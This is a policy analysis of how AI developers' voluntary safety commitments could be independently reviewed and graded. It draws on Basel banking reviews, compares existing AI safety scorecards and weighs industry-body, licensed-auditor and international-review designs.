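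A bank with €10 of capital and €100 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. If using the median estimates raised its risk-weighted assets to €125, its ratio would fall to 8%. In the study, the differences could move a bank's ratio from 10% by as much as two percentage points up or down, though the effect was less than one point for 22 of the 32 banks.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on how risky those borrowers were in absolute terms. In a separate analysis of banks' actual assets, the Committee estimated that up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned, and it attributed the rest to the practices of banks and their supervisors.

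Other studies that year did the same for trading. In the first, 15 banks calculated the capital needed for identical hypothetical portfolios, and for one diversified portfolio the highest figure was more than double the lowest. A follow-up in 2016 covered loans to households and small businesses. Banks don't have these customers in common the way they do large companies, so the study relied more on comparing each bank's estimates with what had happened to its loans.

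The method cannot show which bank's estimate is correct. Governments and big companies default so rarely that no bank had enough cases to prove its estimate right, and a bank far from the median might have been the only accurate one. The Committee also published the results without linking them to named banks. Even so, the studies gave the Committee one of its arguments for the output floor, which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirements by using its own models.

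### The same case file at every developer

A reviewer could give developers a common case file in the same way. The file would describe a fictional model, including its test results, safeguards, planned release date and a few worrying incidents. Each developer would have, say, two weeks to apply its own framework and state whether the model had crossed a threshold, what safeguards the developer would add and whether it would release the model. The developer would cite the passages of its framework that it relied on, and the staff who make real release decisions would have to sign the answer.

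The developers would then judge the file a second time against one common threshold, to help show why they disagree. Suppose ten developers read a file in which a model raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task from 20% to 35%. Under their own frameworks, six would hold the model back and four would release it. If all ten would hold it back under the common threshold, they disagreed because their frameworks have different requirements. If the split stays at six to four, the companies are reading the same evidence differently, and stricter wording alone won't resolve the disagreement.

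Nobody would have to reveal a trade secret, since the model doesn't exist. The exercise would also produce worked examples of what each framework means, which are missing at present. If OpenAI had answered a case about a model that was good at hacking but not very autonomous, the ambiguity over GPT-5.3-Codex might have been noticed before the release.

A developer could easily be stricter in its answers than it would be with a real model that had cost a fortune, when competitors were about to launch. The reviewer could test for this by disguising one of the company's past decisions as a case and comparing the answer with what the company did, but this requires the internal records that the exercise otherwise avoids. The median is also weaker evidence than it is for the banks. There are fewer developers, they share many assumptions, and if all of them are too lenient, the median will be too.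 Catastrophes caused by AI are also rarer than government defaults, so there may be no record of outcomes to check anyone's threshold against.

### Terms for an access agreement

Access is now one of the things companies promise. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge means little without written terms, which both sides should set down before sharing any documents.

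The scope should list the promises under review, the period covered and the kinds of evidence. The reviewer, not the company, should choose which releases to examine, and only after the period has ended. Otherwise the company can tidy the files in advance, as many American accounting firms admitted doing before peer reviews. A company may have a good reason to withdraw a subject halfway through, but the reviewer should publish the withdrawal and the reason.

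Confidentiality rules have to protect the company from the assessor's security failures as well as its indiscretions. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. The assessor could read the most sensitive records at the company's offices and take no copies. The duty of secrecy should cover the evidence but not the finding, because voluntary AI commitments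 lack a regulator like the NRC, which backs up INPO's secret ratings.

Each redaction should carry one of a few agreed reasons, such as that the passage would help attackers, reveal a trade secret or identify a member of staff. The assessor should state whether it accepts the reason and whether the finding depends on the redacted passage. If the company and the assessor disagree, a third person with access to the full text could decide within a fixed time. Many trade secrets in this industry lose their value quickly, so redactions that protect them could expire after, say, 18 months unless the company renews them with an explanation. The public could then check old findings, and assessors would know that their judgement might later face scrutiny.

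The assessor must also have the right to publish without the company's approval. The company could have 30 days to correct errors and request redactions. The report would then come out, along with any reply from the company. The agreement could run for several years to make retaliation harder, so that an assessor who criticises the company in the first year still has access in the second. METR's agreement with Anthropic already gave METR control of its methods and conclusions, which is the most important part.

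Finally, the agreement has to settle what happens when the company refuses to provide something. A refusal has to change the finding, but it doesn't prove that the company broke a promise. The company may be protecting a customer's data or obeying the law. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and a reviewer of developers could do much the same. Suppose the reviewer asks for the test records of ten releases and receives eight, all in order. The finding should be that the company kept its promise in eight cases and that two remain unverified because it refused access. Reporting "eight out of eight" would reward the company for refusing. If one of the missing two is the company's most capable model, the reviewer should give no opinion on the promise as a whole.

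A missing record is different from a withheld one. If the framework requires the company to document its tests and no document exists, that is a deviation. If a developer refuses the whole review, the reviewer should still publish an entry naming it, stating what can be established from public documents and marking every other promise as unverified. Otherwise only companies that let an assessor in, as Anthropic did, would face criticism, and those that refused would appear to have a clean record.

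## Turning findings into a published grade

A review produces separate findings about which promises were kept, which were broken and which nobody could check, but most readers will want a single grade. Researchers and campaigners already publish grades for AI developers, based almost entirely on public information, and small choices of method can change which developers rank highest.

### Disclosure, documents and conduct

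The 53% average for the White House commitments comes from 30 yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues based the wording of the questions on the eight commitments and answered them for 16 companies, giving 480 answers in total. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them answered every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, which makes 76% agreement no better than respectable.

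OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple last with 4. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, and worst on protecting model weights, with about 20%. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

These scores measure disclosure, and they credit a company for a good step even if its other conduct conflicts with that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

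*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025, revised March 2026) grades the quality of the promises themselves. It scores twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well, and 100% if nobody could reasonably ask for more. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider".

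Anthropic's framework came first with 34% and Cohere's last with 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal without inventing anything. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, but none scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk nobody has identified yet.

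Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. A framework's score also does not fall when the company breaks it. For example, xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

The AI Safety Index also covers documents and disclosure, but comes closest to grading conduct. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, such as benchmark results, reported incidents and whistleblower policies. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six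 domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale on which an A+ is worth 4.3. Mistral came last with 0.33. The companies did worst in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and none of them got more than a D+ in that domain.

Only one of the 37 indicators is about the Seoul commitments. It is one of ten in its domain, so if the experts weighted those ten equally, it would account for a sixtieth of the overall grade, although the domain on safety frameworks covers related topics. A company that kept all its Seoul commitments could still lose marks on two other indicators in the same domain, which record whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

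Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. One of the seven panelists, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disagreed with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but OpenAI cannot check whether any one expert was unusually harsh, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

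### Four companies on three scorecards

Only four companies appear on all three scorecards.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank in the top two on every scorecard. Google scores higher than Meta on scorecards that also count published research and model reports, but Meta leads by a point when only the frameworks are graded. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

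This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scorecards are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute had its own experts grade the safety frameworks domain, but it used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the framework study. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third in the study with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, but someone with no connection to G42 should have scored its framework.

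The levels cannot be compared. OpenAI's 83% and 33% don't contradict each other, because the White House asked for fairly simple things and the framework criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has reached. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave IBM 95 points out of 100 for openness about its models, yet IBM is one of the Seoul signatories for which METR found no safety framework, the document they had promised to publish.

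### When silence counts as failure

In the White House study, a company can score zero because it published nothing on a subject or because what it published was not good enough. The 53% is therefore closer to a minimum. It is the share of the promises that companies can be shown to have kept, provided their documents are accurate, and the true figure could be much higher. For example, most companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail.

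Wang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that companies control what they publish, and that at least one company documented each of the security measures. This is a good argument for a grade on openness, but it does not justify telling the public that a company broke its promise. The rule may also favour companies that can afford to write more reports. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

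The same study contains the opposite error. Many companies got full credit for marking audio and images because they make no models that produce either. Suppose a company scores 11 out of 30, or 37%, and four of those points are for this commitment. Without those four questions, it would score seven out of 26, or 27%. Graders need a separate "not applicable" answer so that companies don't get credit for commitments that don't apply to them.

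In the AI Safety Index, the five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that did not, though failing to answer may not be the main reason for the lower ranks. The experts criticised xAI, for example, for the sexual images its chatbot had produced, and it had no survey answers to offset that. But Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not, and the survey alone could easily account for a gap that small.

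The experts also disagreed about what to do with missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treated whistleblowers, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. All three companies got an F for governance. If there had been a category for promises that nobody could verify, the experts could have recorded that none of them knew how these companies treated whistleblowers.

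Reviewers should still penalize companies for withholding information, since otherwise a company's safest policy would be to publish nothing. They could grade openness separately and deny the top overall grade to any company with an important promise still unverified. Readers would then know whether a company did badly because it broke a promise or because it would not show its records.

### One developer and five commitments

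An invented example shows what each method of grading hides. A developer has made five promises, and a reviewer with full access has measured how often it kept each one. The developer scores 100% for both publishing a safety framework and explaining changes to it, 80% for testing models before release, and 60% for protecting model weights. It scores 0% for holding back dangerous models, because the only model that crossed its threshold went on sale without the required safeguards.

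average = (100 + 100 + 80 + 60 + 0) ÷ 5 = 68%

Under the Basel Committee's one-notch rule, the overall grade should be no more than one step above the worst component's grade. If the broken promise on dangerous models is graded non-compliant, the developer can get at best "partially non-compliant", the third of the four grades. A reader would take a score of 68%, by contrast, for a mediocre pass.

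| Method | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68% | One promise failed completely |
| 60% of the weight on dangerous models, 10% on each of the others | 34% | The developer kept two promises perfectly |
| 30% on each of the two publishing promises, 20% on testing, 15% on security, 5% on dangerous models | 85% | The most important promise hardly counts |
| Median | 80% | How bad the worst result is |
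| Number of promises fully kept | 2 of 5 | 80% and 0% count as the same failure |
| One-notch rule | Partially non-compliant at best | How well the developer did on everything else |

Anyone who chooses the weights can therefore move this developer's score from 34% to 85% without changing any of the findings. People can choose weights honestly, or set them without meaning to. Wang and colleagues had seven questions about public reporting and two about rewards for people who report flaws, so public reporting counted three and a half times as much in the overall score. Google scored 77% overall and Microsoft 73%. If the same 480 answers are scored with equal weight for each of the eight commitments, Microsoft leads Google by 74% to 72%.

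An average also treats very different companies alike. A second developer that scores 70, 70, 70, 65 and 65 averages 68%, the same as the first. It falls short on every commitment but has not abandoned any. A reviewer who thinks these lapses have only limited effects could grade it "largely compliant", and most people would probably prefer its lapses to the first developer's.

A drawback of the one-notch rule is that a company can do expensive and useful work without improving its overall grade. If the first developer raises its security score from 60% to 100%, its average rises to 76%, but the cap stays where it was. The reviewer should therefore print the five component grades next to the overall one, in the same type size.

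Now suppose the developer got the zero because it refused to hand over its release records, not because the reviewer found a breach. Leaving the promise out would raise the average to 85%, which would reward the refusal. Counting it as a breach would give 68%, which might be unfair, since the average would be 88% if the developer had kept the promise perfectly. The reviewer can truthfully say only that the score lies between 68% and 88% and that the most important promise is unverified.

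Even a genuine score of 0% is not automatically "non-compliant" in Basel's sense, because that grade depends on the effects of a deviation. A developer that never published its change log on time would also score 0% on that promise, but the effects might be small. Somebody has to decide how much each broken promise matters before applying the cap.

### Materiality without a capital ratio

Basel's assessors could calculate that one of the UK's lenient factors was worth 2.7 percentage points of an average bank's stable funding ratio. AI safety has no such unit. The obvious substitute is expected harm:

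expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a developer skipped a test of whether its model would help with biological weapons. One expert puts the chance that this leads to an attack killing 10,000 people at one in 10,000, or one expected death. Another puts it at one in a million, or 0.01 expected deaths. A grade based on expected deaths would depend on a hundredfold difference that nobody can resolve. The reviewer can't use the company's own estimate either. Stelling and colleagues found no company that published scores for the probability and severity of its risks, and every company scored below 25% for defining a tolerable level of risk that outsiders could check.

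Where Basel's assessors lack data, they judge a deviation by its reach, and a reviewer of AI developers could do the same. The reviewer could ask what harm the promise was meant to prevent, how many people could use the model and for how long before the company fixed the problem, whether other safeguards still worked, and whether the company can undo the mistake. Skipping the same test is more serious when the company releases the model's weights, because it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, though it can switch off one that runs on its own computers.

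For the promise to test before release, the answers to these questions depend on the model. If the untested model is small and clearly weaker than one that has already passed, the deviation is probably not material. If it is the company's most capable model, and millions of people use it for two weeks before the tests are finished, the deviation is material even if the results turn out well, because the company didn't know they would when it released the model. If reviewers excused every such risk that turned out well, they would find fault only after serious harm had occurred.

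Some lapses matter only in combination. A company might test a model late, monitor it poorly and leave the post of safety officer vacant. Each lapse looks harmless if the other two safeguards would catch a problem, but when all three fail together, nothing would. Basel's assessors correct all measurable deviations together for the same reason. The reviewer of a developer should ask what would have happened if a dangerous model had appeared while the lapses overlapped.

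Basel also tests whether a harmless deviation could become significant within three years. This test is useful for AI too, but three years is too long. One year would cover at least one new generation of models. Weak monitoring of a model that can do little on its own might be "potentially material" today and clearly material by the next review.

All of this is judgement, and the reviewer should show readers how reliable it is. Two assessors could classify every deviation separately and publish how often they agreed. Wang and colleagues' two graders disagreed on about a quarter of simple yes-or-no questions, so assessors will probably disagree about materiality at least as often. If assessors wrote down their reasons, later assessors could compare new cases with old ones. Over a few years the decisions would become a kind of case law, and a developer could predict fairly well how a reviewer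 would treat a missed test.

### The draft and the reply

A developer should see a draft of its report, as a country under Basel review does, because it is most likely to notice that the reviewer read the wrong version of a policy or missed a test record. Researchers at Stanford University did something similar for the 2024 edition of their transparency index. Fourteen of the 19 companies they approached sent in reports, then discussed their initial scores with the researchers by email and in meetings. The published reports included information that the companies had never disclosed.

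When companies comment on a draft report, the one with the most lawyers could argue its way to a better grade. To prevent this, the reviewer could give every company the same number of days to respond, accept only evidence of what happened before the cut-off date, and publish a list of every grade that changed between the draft and the final report, with the reason. Such a list might have settled the suspicion that the PCAOB dropped findings after audit firms complained. The draft should also go to only a few named people at each company, since a bad grade could move the share price of a listed developer.

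Letting a company see a draft must not give it the right to block publication. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all twelve got 0% on that criterion.

A developer that still disagrees should be able to reply in the report itself. Mistral's reply to its failing grade appeared in Axios instead. The company argued that the index penalises open models like its own, because the businesses that use them decide what safety controls to add. It also argued that openness lets outsiders scrutinise models and keeps a few companies from deciding in private what is safe.

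Part of this objection is fair. One of the indicators asks whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and Mistral promised a framework at Seoul. Readers who saw the grade and the reply on the same page could quickly tell which part of the objection holds.

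The company's reply should have a fixed maximum length, and the reviewer should print it unedited except for removing confidential material. The reviewer should also note whether there is evidence for each factual claim in the reply, because companies often judge themselves generously. For example, Salesforce claimed credit under the White House commitments for paying people who report security flaws, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because the company had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

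### Corrections and new grades

Graders make mistakes as well. Wang and colleagues give two averages for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%, because their text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points for security, while their detailed table gives it all three points. As a result, Palantir's overall score is 37% in one place and 47% in another. The average overall score for all companies rounds to 53% either way, although the abstract of the conference version gives 54%.

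Anyone can find this mistake because the researchers published every answer, which is a strong argument for publishing the data behind a grade. Confidentiality may protect the Future of Life Institute's experts from pressure, but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without names. If two experts gave a company a B and two gave it an F, its average would be about C-, and readers should know that the experts disagreed.

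The institute's report lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the other grades in the table suggest that the institute rounds down. If it rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have a C+, Anthropic would move up to a B-, and xAI, with 0.65, would have a D- instead of failing. A grader should publish the rounding rule before anyone knows the scores. It should also correct errors in a dated note and keep the old version available, so that people who quoted the wrong grade can see what happened.

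A developer that improves its framework can ask for a new grade for the document, as a country can after amending its rules. But if the developer released an untested model, its grade for conduct in that period should stand, with a note that it has since fixed the problem and that the reviewer has checked the fix.

Every published grade should carry the version and date of the text it applies to, because companies revise their frameworks and a revision can lower the grade. xAI and Google DeepMind both changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and the changes lowered their scores on several criteria. Google DeepMind replaced the three internal councils it had named to review its decisions with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Anthropic's leading score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026, before the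 revised study came out in March.

### How companies responded to earlier scores

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but more than half of the companies took part this time, after little interest at first. The grades have hardly improved. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's grade rose, those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three companies graded both times kept theirs. The institute also added two indicators and one expert, so small changes in grade are weak evidence that a company's practices changed.

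Stanford's transparency index has fared worse. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40, and Meta's from 60 to 31. The researchers changed their criteria for 2025, so some of the fall in scores may come from harder questions. Even so, companies that had been scored publicly for two years evidently didn't feel much pressure to keep cooperating.

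Scores may have more effect through the outsiders who use them than on companies directly. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen (2024), who studied an older index that rates technology companies on users' rights. Using internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups, Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. A customer choosing between two developers, or a legislator drafting a bill, could use a grade in the same way, even if the company doesn't care about it.

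But when a grader relies on companies to volunteer evidence, a company that expects to do badly can withhold it. The Stanford team therefore wrote the reports itself for six companies, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, using an AI agent to help find documents the team had missed. This let it score those companies, though on less evidence than they could have supplied.

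## Three designs for a review system

A lasting review system would have to give its assessors access to companies that don't volunteer, and ensure that a bad finding has consequences for the company. Its designers could give the work to an industry body, to private auditors, or to national authorities whose own performance an international body reviews.

### A body the developers pay for

President Trump signed an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over the enterprise. He summarized it by saying, "They're going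 to be policing each other", as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, but the account by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard describes no role for one company in reviewing another.

The fullest proposal for an industry body is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. It proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices stockbrokers under the SEC's oversight. AI companies would provide most of the body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would cover any company, from any country, whose model passed a threshold on a set of benchmarks.

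At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own in secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, recounts that within three days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

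This body would test models, not check whether developers kept their promises. Members could add that check by lending the body engineers, who would visit another member each year and compare that company's conduct with its framework, much as nuclear operators do. At first, a bad finding would hurt only a company's reputation. Hassabis expects "Frontier Lab" status to carry prestige, so losing it might do some harm. The finding would have real force only once the law made membership a condition of selling in the United States. FINRA's power has a similar basis, since nearly every American brokerage that serves the public must belong to it.

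The members would pay for the body, lend it staff and help write its first tests. They could choose tests that they already pass and that would be expensive for a newcomer. To guard against this, Hassabis proposes federal oversight, independent experts on the board and, eventually, tests that the companies have not seen. These safeguards are fair for the compulsory stage, when a government overseer could overrule the members, but much weaker for the voluntary stage, when a company that disliked its first report could leave.

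### Auditors with a licence

The second design comes from a 2019 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, which *Regulatory Markets* (2026) develops. Governments would license private regulators, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and accredited "independent verification organisations" check whether products achieve them. A developer whose product passed would get a selling point and some protection in court, where a judge could presume the developer had complied unless the other side proved otherwise.

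The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties, turns this idea into legal text. It has two kinds of audit:

| | Yearly compliance audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, by figures for the past three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
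| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are its framework and practices good enough? |
| Who answers it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Minimum frequency | Once a year | Every six months |

The compliance audit, which closely resembles the one in Illinois, checks whether developers keep their promises, but the auditor needs no licence. The licensed verifier also has to determine whether a developer conformed to its framework, so the lack of a licence requirement for auditors matters mainly for developers below the top tier.

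To get a licence, a verifier must submit its methods to the Commerce Department and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It can lose the licence if its methods become obsolete. It can also lose it if a model it verified turns out not to be adequately safe, unless it reported the fault and the developer ignored adequate advice. This gives verifiers a reason to report faults in writing. But nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone, so losing its licence would be the main penalty it faced.

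The standard for the six-monthly assessment is loose. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model that speeds up medical research is worth a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster. A forum post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, compares the bill's assessments with those under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in which auditors attest to a company's financial controls, and warns that such assessments drift towards box-ticking if the standard has no floor. The bill does require the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, which could provide that floor.

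A related problem is that "audited" can mean almost anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. Publishing the level would show readers how thorough an audit was. The contributors come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, SaferAI, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, a product-testing firm. They know the subject, but some of their organisations would be obvious candidates to audit or insure developers, so a government that adopted the levels should have someone outside the trade check them.

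### Auditors without one

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text that requires an outside evaluation every 180 days but leaves the penalty amounts in brackets or blank.

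Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The history of accounting firms that chose their own reviewers supports this prediction. The bill does not include a licence for evaluators, although Clark, who helped to invent the licensed version, is a co-founder of Anthropic.

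The draft would make it hard to act on a bad evaluation. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The court's first order would last 45 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could instead suspend a model by an emergency order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting a federal agency that could block a release immediately, a power the draft would not give the department.

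Both bills would override much of the state legislation on advanced AI, including the law that created the Illinois audit. If Congress passed Anthropic's draft as leaked, unvetted evaluators would replace auditors who at least have to apply a state's legal requirements. Hashim preferred some parts of the draft to the FRONTIER Act, such as the provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

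Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He also promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. A state could then bring back something like a licence. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, partly because an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

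A licence would not remove that problem, because under the FRONTIER Act the developer still chooses and pays its verifier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if their assessments were wrong. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, defends competing verifiers by saying they would be "accountable for real-world outcomes" (Fathom). But the relevant outcomes are rare disasters, so a lenient verifier could keep a perfect record for years. A better defence is that the Commerce Department could order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. Similar rechecks were part of the experiment that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

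### National authorities with an inspector of their own

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, "not firms or AI projects". Each country's regulator would apply common minimum standards to the companies in its country, and the organisation would check whether the regulator did so. The design borrows from ICAO, the aviation agency, and the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' efforts against money laundering.

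Unlike the Basel Committee, this organisation would be backed by trade restrictions. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries. A country might have to write these bans into its own law to get certified. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it, whereas they usually have to act together to enforce anything.

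UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave new publicity to the idea of an international regime in November 2026. At the end of a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

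The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These calls don't specify who would review whom. They fit Trager and colleagues' design, but they would also fit a UN body that inspected companies directly, which would be much harder to negotiate.

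An international reviewer would find very different national rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these jurisdictions cover much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the general-purpose models they cover, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. The others rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces, so officials in two countries could disagree about whether any rule applied to the same model.

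This design is weakest against the United States, the country that matters most. Nine of the twelve developers with published frameworks are American, and few governments would cut their economies off from all nine because an international body had refused to certify it. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries and expanding. A group that included the United States could put great pressure on countries that depend on American chips and the American market, but a group without it would have to risk its members' own access to the best models. The mixed record of Basel's reviews is another reason for doubt, since they have done little to overcome opposition in large jurisdictions.

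The design also has to produce findings about companies. People could learn no more about one developer from its country's certificate than they could about Credit Suisse from Switzerland's top grade. The organisation could fix this by certifying only countries whose authorities publish a yearly finding on each developer. Trager and colleagues do not mention this condition in the summary of their plan.

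### The same four cases

The table shows how each design would probably handle four problems. In the column for the industry body, members review one another's conduct and also have their models tested.

| Case | Industry body | Private auditors | National authorities under international review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous commitment | Members' engineers agree on a meaning | The developer's auditor decides | The national authority decides |
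| A weakened framework | Little reaction if other members have done the same | A licensed verifier can call the new text inadequate | Allowed, down to the common minimum |
| A refusal of access | Expulsion | FRONTIER Act: up to $1 million a day; Anthropic's draft: amount not settled | Whatever penalty national law provides |
| No assessor in the developer's home country | Covered if it wants to sell in the United States | Covered if it does business in the United States | International body can monitor the company if the country agrees |

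The dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex is a good test of the first case. Engineers from other developers would understand OpenAI's technical argument at once, but they would probably prefer a lenient reading because a strict one could be used against their own companies the following year. A private auditor would also have a reason to be lenient, since it would want to keep OpenAI as a client. A national authority has less reason to favour either reading, though authorities in different countries might rule differently on similar wording. The international body could collect these rulings and ask an authority to explain one that differed from the rest.

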